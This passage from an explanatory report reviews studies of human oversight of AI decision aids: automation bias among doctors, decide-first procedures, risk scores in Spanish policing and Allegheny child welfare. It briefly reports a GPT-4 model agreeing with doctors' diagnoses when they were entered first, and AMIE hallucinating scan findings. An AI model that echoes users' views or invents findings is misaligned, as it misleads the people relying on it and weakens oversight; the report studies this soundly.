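| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 35% (8 of 23) | 92% (23 of 25) |

Doctors who saw no support for a wrong AI answer almost always rejected it, so they were not simply deferring to the AI. Those who thought a citation supported the wrong answer gave up their own correct one in 15 of 23 cases. These doctors had read the source, as advocates of verifiable AI ask reviewers to do, and were more convinced of the wrong answer afterwards.

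The counts in the bottom row are small, and nobody assigned supportive citations at random. A doctor who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read its citations more generously, even though doctors were told to judge the two separately. The pattern still fits the home-care case. Tom read the hospital letter but followed the refusal because the therapist's assessment seemed conclusive, although a source can support an answer in general without applying to a particular patient.

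CORA also raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. Doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

### How far expertise protects

Dratsch and colleagues tested the effect of expertise by showing mammograms to 27 radiologists with different amounts of experience. For each image, the radiologists saw a suggested BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious the image looks, and then assigned their own. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. According to Sánchez, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence in the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

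| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the AI's suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced readers were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced, although they were still wrong more often than not. A clinic that tested its staff only on cases the software got right would conclude that experience made no difference, and might replace its most experienced readers with cheaper ones.

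The falls overstate the harm because the middle column shows performance with correct suggestions, not unaided performance. A novice who gets 80% right with correct suggestions might get 60% right alone, in which case a third of the 60-point fall would come from losing correct suggestions rather than from being misled. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* avoids this problem by comparing readings of brain scans with and without AI. The AI raised false alarms about aneurysms, which are weak, bulging spots in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 such scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 7 of 30 after seeing its findings. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

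The last group's complete resistance is encouraging, but the study had only nine readers. Expertise may also help most with false alarms, because the reader can check the marked spot and recognise a harmless variation after seeing hundreds of others in that artery. When the AI misses something, there is no mark to check. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service, whose median detection of cancers that the AI missed fell from 71% without it to 39% with it, even though screening was their usual work.

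In Gaube and colleagues' study, 28% of radiologists accepted both pieces of wrong advice, compared with 42% of the less specialised doctors. Another 28% of radiologists rejected both, compared with 17% of the less specialised doctors. None of the individual characteristics that the researchers measured, including experience and attitude to AI, predicted who would follow wrong advice.

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) take a more optimistic view in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*. They counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on matters in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend, and two gave experts a task unlike their real work. Three found bias among experts doing realistic tasks, but with much weaker evidence. (These three groups add up to ten,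 not nine, so the counts are approximate.) All four studies that found no bias also used experts on realistic tasks. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the bias in earlier research came from participants who had no reason to review the AI's answers properly.

This suspicion is reasonable for online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. It is less convincing for the radiologists in the mammogram experiment, who were doing work similar to their daily job and still followed many wrong suggestions. But the experiment may still have differed too much from that job. No patient depended on their ratings, and nobody could sue them over a missed cancer. After a perfect start, the supposed AI was also wrong on 30% of the test cases, an error rate no clinic would tolerate for long.

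Evidence from real screening is much more reassuring. The MASAI trial, which Sánchez also reviews, assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to AI-supported screening or to the standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. If radiologists had been overlooking many cancers that the software did not mark, more cancers should have surfaced between screening rounds. The rate of these cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, so any such losses were too small to outweigh the gains. An accurate tool can improve experts' detection overall even if it makes them somewhat worse on the cases it gets wrong.

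That benefit depends partly on the experts keeping their skill. Sánchez reports a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors in Poland. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before their centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI in the three months after. The patients may have differed between the two periods, and nobody knows whether the decline lasted. If AI caused the decline, experience would protect doctors less as they came to rely on the tool.

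### Cardiologists who caught an AI's errors

Doctors reviewing an AI's reports did well in a trial of AMIE, an experimental medical AI that Google built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 107 real patients, many with suspected inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists from a pool of nine assessed each patient. One had AMIE's report and could question AMIE in a chat window, while the other worked without AMIE. Specialists in inherited heart disease then compared the two assessments without knowing which cardiologist had used AMIE.

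They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assessments made with AMIE and 24.3% of those made without it. Important content was missing from 17.8% of the assessments made with AMIE and 37.4% of those made without it. The drop in omissions matters most here, because an AI that leaves some things out can still remind a doctor of others she would have left out.

The cardiologists reported that AMIE had a probably clinically significant hallucination in seven cases (6.5%). In one, AMIE described abnormal muscle ridges in the heart's main pumping chamber that the scan report did not mention, and withdrew the claim when the cardiologist asked about it. O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude that under a cardiologist's supervision, hallucinations "are most often identified". The 6.5% figure is not enough to show this, because it includes only the hallucinations that cardiologists noticed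 and reported. The specialists' blind comparison is better evidence, because it found fewer serious errors in these cardiologists' final assessments than in those of colleagues working alone, despite any hallucinations the cardiologists missed.

Much of the contrast with the Pakistani trial comes from what each team compared. Qazi and colleagues compared flawed AI with flawless AI, so the flaws could only lower the score or leave it unchanged. O'Sullivan and colleagues compared an AI that was sometimes wrong with no AI, so their result also reflected the benefit of its good advice. Nobody planted errors in AMIE's reports, and serious ones were presumably far rarer than the three in six that the Pakistani doctors faced. The same doctors using the same system could show both results, as the dermatologists did with CORA.

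The cardiologists were also better able to check the AI's work. They could question AMIE, whereas doctors in the Pakistani trial were given prepared recommendations and may not have been able to ask about them. The cardiologists could also look at the original heart scans and traces, while AMIE had only the written reports. In one case AMIE flagged that two scans gave different values for how much blood the heart pumped out with each beat, and concluded that one of them must be wrong. Both were right, because the patient had been treated between the scans, but AMIE did not have the dates. The cardiologist found the explanation in the patient's chart.

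## Deciding before seeing the AI's answer: the heart-sound experiment

The cardiologists who reviewed AMIE's reports could form their own view of a patient from the scans and the chart. A decide-first procedure requires reviewers to do this before they see the AI's answer. The reviewer studies the case alone and records a decision, sometimes with a confidence rating. The software then shows her the AI's recommendation, and she keeps or changes her decision. It stores her first and final decisions, so a manager can later see how often she changed her mind and in which direction.

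Deciding before seeing the AI's answer should help mainly by limiting anchoring, the pull of an answer seen first. Gaube and colleagues suggest that a proposed diagnosis can also steer a doctor's attention towards features that fit it. A doctor who examines the X-ray before seeing the AI's diagnosis has searched it at least once without that influence.

Deciding first also exposes disagreement. An officer who reads the AI's recommendation to refuse home care before she opens the file may never discover that she would have granted the request. If she has already written "grant", she has two conflicting answers and needs a reason to give one up. In *Nothing works without the doctor*, a 2022 interview study, a large proportion of physicians who had tried an AI tool preferred to complete their own assessment before using its recommendation.

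### Early support from an experiment with meals

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 online participants to look at photographs of meals, pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think: they decided first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the AI's answer, or had to click a button to see it.

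| | No AI | AI's answer shown immediately | Designs meant to make people think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

The three designs reduced over-reliance, but people who used them still did much worse on the AI's mistakes than people who had no AI. Their overall accuracy barely improved, so they must have done slightly worse when the AI was right (roughly 67% against 72%, judging from the averages). The researchers pooled the three designs and found no significant differences between them. The experiment is therefore evidence that slowing people down can help, but it does not show that deciding first works better than the other two designs.

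According to the abstract, people gave their worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, but the average ratings differ less than this suggests. Participants rated their wish to use the system often at 3.62 out of 5 with the three designs and 3.78 without them, a difference that could be chance, although they found the three designs significantly more complex. The pattern is clearer between individuals, where those who liked and trusted the system most did worst when it was wrong. Perhaps people who accept every suggestion have an easier time. Whatever the reason, an organisation that chose its review software by user satisfaction could well choose the version that lets more errors through.

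People can be expected to resist such designs. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes an analysis of more than 100 studies that found people generally prefer to avoid mental effort. Buçinca and colleagues also found that the designs were more helpful to people who enjoy demanding thought. A gentler version gives only part of the explanation, so users have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) found that this reduced over-reliance among people looking for the shortest path through a network or correcting a text.

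### Forty heart sounds and a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested the procedure on 48 people with medical training, using an AI that became steadily worse (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*). Participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds, saw two pictures of each, and classified each sound as normal or abnormal. The researchers told everyone that the AI had reached 96% accuracy in validation.

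Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half first listened to the recording, classified it and rated their confidence. They then saw the recommendation, could replay the recording, and gave a final answer. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves, so that nine of the first ten were right, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. For the last ten recordings, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different sound, as an extra sign that the system had broken down.

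| Recordings | AI's accuracy | Participants' accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 90% | 81% |
| 11–20 | 60% | Above the AI's, below unaided accuracy |
| 21–30 | 50% | Above the AI's, below unaided accuracy |
| 31–40 | 0% | 58% (AI first 65%, decide-first 52%) |

Unaided accuracy is the accuracy of the decide-first group's initial answers, which did not change significantly over the four blocks. Participants therefore did worse than the AI while it was good, and worse than they would have done alone once it was bad. Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight. The person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. In every block, participants missed one of these standards.

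Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, three from each group. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed a decline, ten from the group that saw the AI's answer first and eight from the group that decided first. After ten wrong recommendations in a row, average agreement with the statement "I trust the system" had fallen only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, where 3 is neutral.

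The decide-first group scored 52% in the last block, 12.5 points below the other group. The spread of individual scores implies a margin of error of about 14 points either way on that gap, so the last block alone does not establish that deciding first did harm. The groups' scores did change in significantly different ways over the four blocks (p = 0.037). Over all 40 recordings, however, the groups did about equally well, so the decide-first group was probably slightly ahead in an earlier block. The safer conclusion is that deciding first brought no overall benefit, although the researchers had predicted one.

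The last block was also artificial, which gave the procedure little chance to help. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong, so it contradicted every correct first answer and confirmed every incorrect one. Reconsidering after seeing the AI's answer could therefore do little except lower the score. Hospitals are unlikely to encounter an AI that is always wrong, and a doctor who recognised one could reach perfect accuracy by reversing every recommendation.

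### Why participants doubted themselves

Participants in the decide-first group became less confident in their first answers, although those answers did not become less accurate. Their confidence also fell before their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues cautiously suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to question their own judgment when they should have questioned the system.

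Giving way to the AI was sensible on any one recording. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time, believes that the AI is right 96% of the time, and assumes that their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 recordings, she expects to disagree with the AI about 22 times and expects it to be right in 19 of those, so she should normally give way. If the AI becomes less accurate, they will disagree more often. They will disagree on half of the recordings if its accuracy drops to 50%, and on 80 in 100 if it is always wrong. But she will notice the change only if she counts the disagreements, which the procedure doesn't require.

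Software could count the disagreements for her, since it has stored both answers. A hospital that compared first answers with the AI's recommendations every week would notice if disagreements jumped, and if they jumped for all of its doctors at once, the AI would be the more likely cause. Deciding first might therefore help a hospital discover that its AI has deteriorated, even if it fails to protect an individual decision. This use of the records is untested, but it fits the researchers' recommendation that hospitals and developers should monitor for malfunctions, because doctors treating patients under time pressure can't easily do so.

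The mismatched pictures may also explain the results in the last block, by making participants less sure of what they had heard and more willing to defer to the AI. The researchers cannot separate this effect from that of the AI's errors. But participants' first answers stayed about as accurate, so the mismatch does not seem to have made the sounds much harder to classify.

Inexperience is another possible explanation. Of the 48 participants, 18 were final-year students, 19 were junior doctors working under supervision, and 11 were experienced doctors. A student has good reason to defer to a system said to be right 96% of the time. The researchers reached the same conclusions after adjusting for work experience and self-rated listening skill. Still, a sample with only 11 experienced doctors, from various specialties, is weak evidence of how cardiologists would perform, especially in a clinic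 where they could examine the patient and order a scan.

### When the AI is good

A decide-first procedure has drawbacks if the AI is usually right. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 US doctors up to six written cases and a specially instructed version of GPT-4. Some doctors saw the AI's analysis first. Others worked out their own answers with ordinary reference sources, then submitted them to the AI and could revise them.

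Doctors who decided first scored 75% before they saw the AI's analysis and 82% afterwards. Those who saw the analysis first scored 85%. The three-point gap could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts of the answer that a doctor would act on, doctors who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16). Among doctors who followed the instructions, deciding first took about a minute and a half longer per case.

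The AI scored 87% alone, and the researchers planted no errors in its answers, so doctors mostly gained by moving towards them. The trial is therefore a fair test of what doctors lose by deciding first when the AI is good, but it didn't test whether deciding first protects against a bad AI.

The doctors' answers also influenced the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list of possible diagnoses included all three of the doctor's own 48% of the time when the doctor had entered them first, but only 3% of the time when the AI had gone first. This happened even though the AI had been instructed to analyse the case independently. Everett and colleagues connect this to language models' tendency to agree with their users. A council officer who types "I would grant this" before asking for the assistant's view may get agreement that carries no information, so the software should keep her first judgment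 where the AI cannot read it.

### How far an answer moves

Anchoring is easiest to measure when the answers are numbers. Researchers divide the distance a person moved by the distance between her first answer and the advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a pathologist first estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, the AI's estimate is 20%, and she settles on 30%, the weight is (30 − 40) / (20 − 40) = 0.5. The weight is 0 if she ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it.

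In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to make such estimates for 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI. In their final answers, the experts gave almost as much weight to the AI's estimate (0.44) as to their own earlier one (0.55). With a ten-second countdown, the two weights were nearly equal, at 0.48 and 0.50. Even poor AI estimates influenced the experts' answers, though less strongly, and more experienced participants relied less on the AI's estimates.

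On average, the AI brought the estimates closer to the truth. But the laboratory also needs to know whether a sample contains at least 25% tumour cells, because a genetic test may miss mutations in samples below that level. With the AI's support, experts' estimates moved from the wrong side of this threshold to the right side 29 times, and from the right side to the wrong side 38 times. Those 38 cases are about 7% of the 560 estimates made with the AI. They would be a larger share of the cases at risk, in which the expert had been right and the AI was wrong. If there were 150 such cases, for example, 38 would be about 25%.

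Some of the 38 might have happened without any AI, since a pathologist who repeats one of these notoriously variable estimates after two weeks may well get a different number. No group repeated the task unaided, so the study cannot show how many. It also did not test a decide-first procedure as an office would use one, because the experts received the advice two weeks after their first estimate. An expert who had written "30%" a minute earlier might have been less willing to change it.

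### Doctors who saw the results

The heart-sound participants could judge the AI only by what they heard themselves. In an experiment in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), doctors learned the outcome of every decision, but most still did not realise that the AI's classification was worthless. An AI had supposedly labelled each of 60 fictitious patients as highly or weakly sensitive to a new drug. The doctor saw the label, chose whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels made no difference to recovery. In a second experiment, with different doctors, the drug made no difference either.

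| | Working drug, "high" label | Working drug, "low" label | Useless drug, "high" label | Useless drug, "low" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate with the drug | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery rate without it | 20% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Patients whom doctors treated | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Doctors' average rating of the drug (0–100) | 70 | 51 | 68 | 47 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

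The labels affected which evidence the doctors collected. The average doctor gave the useless drug to about 23 of the 30 patients with a "high" label and saw about 16 of them recover. That left about seven untreated patients for comparison, and about five of them recovered. The two rates are about the same, but 16 recoveries after treatment make a stronger impression than five without it. Vinas and colleagues found that doctors who gave the useless drug more often tended to rate it more highly.

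The task was very simple, and the doctors had no hint that the AI might be experimental, so they could reasonably have assumed it had been validated. The researchers mention having doctors decide before seeing the AI's answer, but they did not test this. It would probably have helped little here, because the doctors knew nothing about a patient except the AI's label and could only have guessed without it. They would have learned more by treating some patients against the label and recording who recovered.

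### What a first judgment needs

A first judgment is worth recording only if the reviewer has the skill and information to do better than guess, and knows what to do when the AI disagrees. The doctors who used CORA also answered first, but they often gave up correct answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. Most of the farm analysts who had taken a side gave in when the agent argued for the other.

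Doctors expect to be firmer when they disagree with an AI. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In* (2025) counts 18 studies in which majorities of 64% to 86% said physicians would then trust their own judgment or consult a senior colleague. *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* (2025) points out that two doctors who disagree can explain their reasoning to each other and may find each other's blind spots, whereas it is unclear how much weight to give an algorithm's output.

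An example in In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* shows how much depends on the rule for settling disagreements. In the example, an AI diagnoses 90% of patients correctly and doctors diagnose 80% correctly. The article asks how the doctors could tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose each diagnosis is a choice between two options, and the AI's mistakes are unrelated to the doctors'. Out of 100 patients, the doctor and the AI would both be right about 72, both wrong about two, and disagree about 26. The AI would be right in 18 of the disagreements and the doctor in eight.

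| What happens when they disagree | Correct diagnoses out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The doctor keeps her own answer | 80 |
| The doctor adopts the AI's answer | 90 |
| A second doctor, no better than the first, decides independently | 93 |

Sending disagreements to a second doctor works better than either of the other rules, and the second doctor has to see only 26 patients. This works only if the first doctor answers independently of the AI. If the first doctor saw the AI's answer first and followed it, most of the disagreements would disappear. The real gain would be smaller, because the doctors and the AI tend to get the same difficult cases wrong.

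A team led by Pranav Rajpurkar, who develops medical AI at Harvard, studied 227 radiologists and found that they gave an AI's answers too little weight, the opposite of automation bias, according to *Third annual transplant AI symposium* (2026). As a result, seeing the AI's answers did not improve their average accuracy, even though the AI outperformed most of them. Rajpurkar proposes showing AI advice only to clinicians who are unsure, which would require them to form a view and judge their own confidence first. But a doctor who is confident and wrong would never see the advice that might correct her.

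In the home-care case, deciding first would help Meera if the hospital letter is in the file, because she would have to read the file to reach a decision, without a tidy list of reasons to make her feel she had read enough. Tom might still talk himself out of his first answer after reading the assistant's argument. Ruth would have a record of her disagreement, but she would still have no box to tick unless the council sends disagreements to a colleague.

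If the hospital never sent the letter, deciding first offers no protection and could make matters worse. The officer reads the therapist's assessment, the family doctor's summary and the application form, writes "refuse", and then sees that the AI also recommended refusal. The two judgments seem to confirm each other, but both rest on the same three documents. In the hospital example, doctor and AI were both wrong about only two patients in 100 because their mistakes were unrelated. When the officer and the AI are both missing the same fact, they will make the same mistake far more often, and no rule about disagreements will catch it because they agree.

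The form for the first judgment could let the officer answer that she cannot decide yet, before a fluent recommendation makes that answer less likely. It could also ask which fact the decision depends on and how old the evidence for it is. None of these experiments tested such questions. In this case, the officer would have to write that the decision depends on whether a 79-year-old woman can still dress herself and that this was last checked in the spring, and the officer could then phone the applicant to ask.

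## Overriding a risk score: police in Spain and child-welfare workers in Pennsylvania

An officer who phones the applicant still needs the power to act on what she hears. Ruth lacked that power, but staff in two public systems have at least some of it. Police in Spain can raise the risk level that software assigns to a woman who reports a violent partner. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, see a risk score when someone reports a family, but can override it when deciding whether to investigate. The Spanish officers seem to have rarely changed the level. The Allegheny workers often overrode the score, and did so more often when it was wrong.

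### A level that officers may only raise

Spain's Interior Ministry launched the system, called VioGén, in 2007 across Spain except in Catalonia and the Basque Country. When a woman reports violence by a current or former partner, an officer fills in a questionnaire. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, describes a version with 35 indicators, including threats, the use of weapons and extreme jealousy. The officer marks each indicator as present or absent. The software then adds up the weights assigned to those present and converts the total into one of five risk levels.

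| Level | Points, in an earlier version of the form | Share of active cases, 2021 | Next assessment due within |
|---|---|---|---|
| No appreciable risk | up to 9.4 | 45.3% | 90 days |
| Low | 9.4 to 21.9 | 41.8% | 60 days |
| Medium | 21.9 to 34.7 | 12.0% | 30 days |
| High | 34.7 to 45.3 | 0.8% | 7 days |
| Extreme | over 45.3 | 0.02% | 72 hours |

The level determines which protective measures the police must take. The designers therefore set the thresholds partly to match the resources available for protection. Eticas objects that a woman's chance of protection then depends on budgets as well as on the danger she faces. Police forces with limited staff do have to set priorities, but an officer who reads "low" may think the woman is fairly safe, when the rating partly means that other women have priority.

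Since 2019, a second calculation has estimated the risk of homicide and automatically moved some cases to a higher level. The officer can then raise the level further but cannot lower it, according to the *Guía de procedimiento 2020* (2020), a police manual from the ministry's Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios.

Officers kept VioGén's automatic risk level in 95% of cases, and Eticas concludes that VioGén is in practice an automated system with minimal human oversight. However, Eticas took the figure from a 2014 doctoral thesis that predates the version it audited, and high agreement does not prove that officers were deferring. The officer fills in the form herself, so the level already reflects much of what she knows. She can also influence the level without overriding it, through her answers to borderline questions, and nobody has counted how often officers do this. Under the earlier thresholds,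 a woman with 21.5 points was rated low risk, and one more indicator worth half a point would have moved her to medium.

Research from the pandemic, cited by Eticas, provides better evidence of deference. Officers had more work then and seemed to rely more on the automatic level. If they had kept the level only because they agreed with it, their workload should have made no difference.

### Women whom the system rated too low

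AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* describes the case of Itziar P., which an officer reported as low risk. She asked a judge to forbid her husband to see their children. The judge refused, partly because of the police rating, and seven months later her husband killed both children. An officer could have raised the rating at the police station, before the court treated it as evidence.

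To find out how common such failures were, Eticas examined 126 killings between 2009 and 2019 in which the woman had already reported violence to the police. In 71 of them (56%), the woman had no protection order. Eticas counts these as cases that VioGén rated too low. But the ministry did not give Eticas the ratings, and judges decide on protection orders, so some of these women may have had a higher rating and still received no order.

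In each year from 2015 to 2021, between 87% and 94% of active cases were in the two lowest levels. If the system as a whole had been no better than chance at directing protection to the women in most danger, one might expect about nine in ten of the victims to have gone without protection, rather than 56%. This comparison is rough, because a court order is not the same as a police rating, but it suggests that the system did direct protection towards women in danger, while missing more than half of those who were later killed.

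Martínez Garay (2025), in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, urges caution about blaming VioGén for homicides, because they are so rare. In the first half of 2021, Spanish police received 70,723 reports of partner violence, and partners killed 21 women, or about three for every 10,000 reports. The developers state that the homicide calculation detects 84% of killings and correctly does not flag 60% of other cases. If three of 10,000 women will be killed, it would flag two or three of those three, along with about 4,000 women who will not be killed.

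An officer has the same problem when she acts on her own fears. If she raises a risk level because she thinks a man may kill his wife, in nearly every case he would not have killed her even if the officer had left the level alone. She cannot find out whether raising it prevented a death, though her colleagues can see the extra work it caused.

Martínez Garay finds that the ratings identify women at low risk well but are weaker at the top of the scale, where many women are not assaulted again, partly because the police protect them. She also finds signs in incomplete data that women born abroad are less well protected.

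Some errors in the risk score come from the answers women give. Eticas interviewed 31 survivors, and over 80% of them described problems with the questionnaire. Eticas found them through a survivors' foundation, so the percentage may not hold for all women who report. Many women answer the questionnaire straight after an assault, and one had an anxiety attack during the questions. If a woman in shock does not mention a threat, the officer marks it as absent. The resulting low risk level fits everything the officer has heard, so the officer, like Meera, has no reason to doubt it.

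### What changed in 2025

The successor, VioGén-2, has been running since October 2024, and the new police protocol started on 1 July 2025, according to Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy (2025). The protocol, part of the Ministry of the Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), abolishes the level "no appreciable risk" because some women at that level later suffered serious assaults. The software uses no machine learning. Officers still cannot lower the risk level, but they may raise it based on signs that the questionnaire does not cover.

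The new name is more accurate, but it does not necessarily bring more protection. Police must now reassess women rated low risk within 60 days if they have a court order in force, and within 90 days if they do not. According to a poster by Martínez Garay, García Ortiz and colleagues, the old limits were 60 days for low risk and 90 for no appreciable risk. A woman with no court order who is rated low risk under both systems may therefore wait a month longer than before.

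Changes to how officers gather information may matter more. Officers must try to check the woman's account against other sources, such as witnesses and documents, and give as few "not known" answers as possible. They must rate the risk before she leaves the station, but they have up to 72 hours to complete the final version. This gives them time to find facts missing from the first version, which the power to override does not provide by itself.

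### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, workers on a child-abuse hotline decide which reports the county should investigate. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. For each child, it uses county records on welfare, crime and health to estimate the probability that the agency will remove the child from home and the probability that someone will report the family again. It converts these probabilities into scores from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, the tool marks the case as a "mandatory" investigation. The worker can still decide against investigating, but only with a supervisor's approval.

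For some time, a fault caused the software to read certain records as zero, which gave some families the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to study how workers treat unplanned errors. They recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with the workers' decisions up to December 2017. They excluded cases in which workers had no choice, such as reports of sexual abuse, which the law requires the county to investigate. The remaining 11,802 reports came from before and after the tool's introduction.

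| Reports | Share that workers sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| All reports, before and after the tool | about 45% |
| Reports that deserved the "mandatory" mark, before the tool | 58% |
| Reports that deserved the mark, after the tool | 71% |
| Reports that carried the mark | 66% |
| Reports that carried the mark by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
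| Displayed score of 11–15, all others | about 30% |

The tool clearly influenced the workers, because they investigated more of the high-risk families after it was introduced. But they declined to investigate 34% of the marked reports, and 43% of those marked by mistake. They were even better at catching scores that were too low. Among reports that should have been marked, they investigated about the same share regardless of the score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

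Workers could do this without realising that the software was faulty, because they heard the call and could open the county's records, where the information the tool had read as zero was still correct. A history of earlier reports gave them a definite reason to investigate. Scores that were too high were harder to correct, because a worker who looks into such a case finds only that nothing very alarming is there. Outside the top band, workers investigated families with inflated scores about as often as others with the same displayed score.

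The visits that followed support the workers' choices. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11–15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and for 15% of the rest. The social workers may have relied on the same records, however, so their decisions are not fully independent confirmation. No one knows what visits to the families who were not investigated would have found. The "correct" score is only what the model would have calculated without the fault, so the study does not show that workers can detect the model's ordinary mistakes.

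De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the workers had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. New staff who have always had a score might do worse. The tool also gave no reasons. The researchers suggest that showing the data behind each score might have exposed the fault, or might have discouraged workers from opening the records themselves. The second possibility is quite plausible given the MIT Solve results, in which screeners reversed fewer wrong rejections after reading the AI's reasons.

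Workers also had information that even a correct score would not have contained, such as what the caller had said and whether the county had recently investigated the family. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms* (2020) describes research in which affected communities distrusted child-welfare algorithms, in part because the tools did not account for context. Workers' knowledge partly answers this common criticism. The communities also feared that the algorithms would perpetuate bias, and good overrides cannot resolve that concern. The tool relies on public records, so it has more data on families who have asked the state for help. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers followed the highest scores about equally often in rich and poor neighbourhoods, but that does not show that the scores were fair.

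### What it costs to disagree

Ruth hesitated because her form did not allow the override she wanted. Workers can also hesitate when the rules allow an override but make it harder than agreeing. In Allegheny County, a worker who sends a marked case for investigation needs nobody's permission. If she wants to close it, she has to convince her supervisor, and if the child later comes to harm, there will be a record that she went against the software's warning. Before the tool was introduced, workers declined to investigate 42% of the reports that qualified for the mark, and afterwards 29%. Some workers presumably learned something from the score, while others may just have wanted to avoid asking a supervisor, and the study cannot separate the two. A supervisor's approval can also make an override easier, because the supervisor shares the responsibility.

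Requiring a written reason only for overrides has a similar effect. Suppose a reviewer handles 40 cases a day, wants to override four of them, and needs ten minutes to justify each override. She can save 40 minutes by agreeing with everything. If every decision required a one-minute note instead, she would spend the same 40 minutes on notes but could no longer save time by agreeing. The notes would still be weak evidence of independent thought, given how often the farm analysts repeated the agent's arguments as their own.

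When an officer in Spain raises a woman's risk level because of a suspicion that the questionnaire did not capture, the main drawback is more work for a busy force. Under the 2025 protocol, police reassess a low-risk woman who has no court order about four times a year, a medium-risk woman about 12 times, and a high-risk woman about 52 times. The protective measures for each level are compulsory, and an officer whose unit cannot provide them has to notify whoever controls the resources and record the problem in the system. El Periódico de Ceuta reports that police were monitoring 101,962 cases in 2024, 22.3% more than the year before.

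Following the procedure also protects the officer. The Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios describes the ministry's earlier instruction as compulsory and as a source of legal certainty for officers. Making the procedure compulsory has a reasonable aim, since women in similar danger should get similar protection wherever they report it. But an officer who leaves a low rating unchanged can point to the protocol if an assault follows, while an officer who raises a rating has only her own judgment to point to if nothing happens.

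### How mock juries assign blame

Experiments on medical negligence show how outsiders might judge a professional who disagrees with an AI. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2020) gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four stories in which an AI recommended either standard or unusual treatment and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors more leniently for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, participants showed no similar leniency towards doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care.

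Stremitzer told Relias Media, in *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*, that doctors who strongly believe the AI is wrong should still not follow it, because they could prevent harm. This advice is good for patients but less comfortable for doctors, because a patient who avoids harm has no reason to testify in court that the override was right.

Newer experiments concern radiologists who miss something on a scan. Medicine@Brown (2025) describes one by Bernstein and colleagues. When the AI had also missed a brain bleed, half of the participants sided with the patient against the radiologist, and notably more did so when the AI had found the bleed. Telling participants how often the AI wrongly clears a scan reduced the share siding with the patient from a half to a third when both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed.

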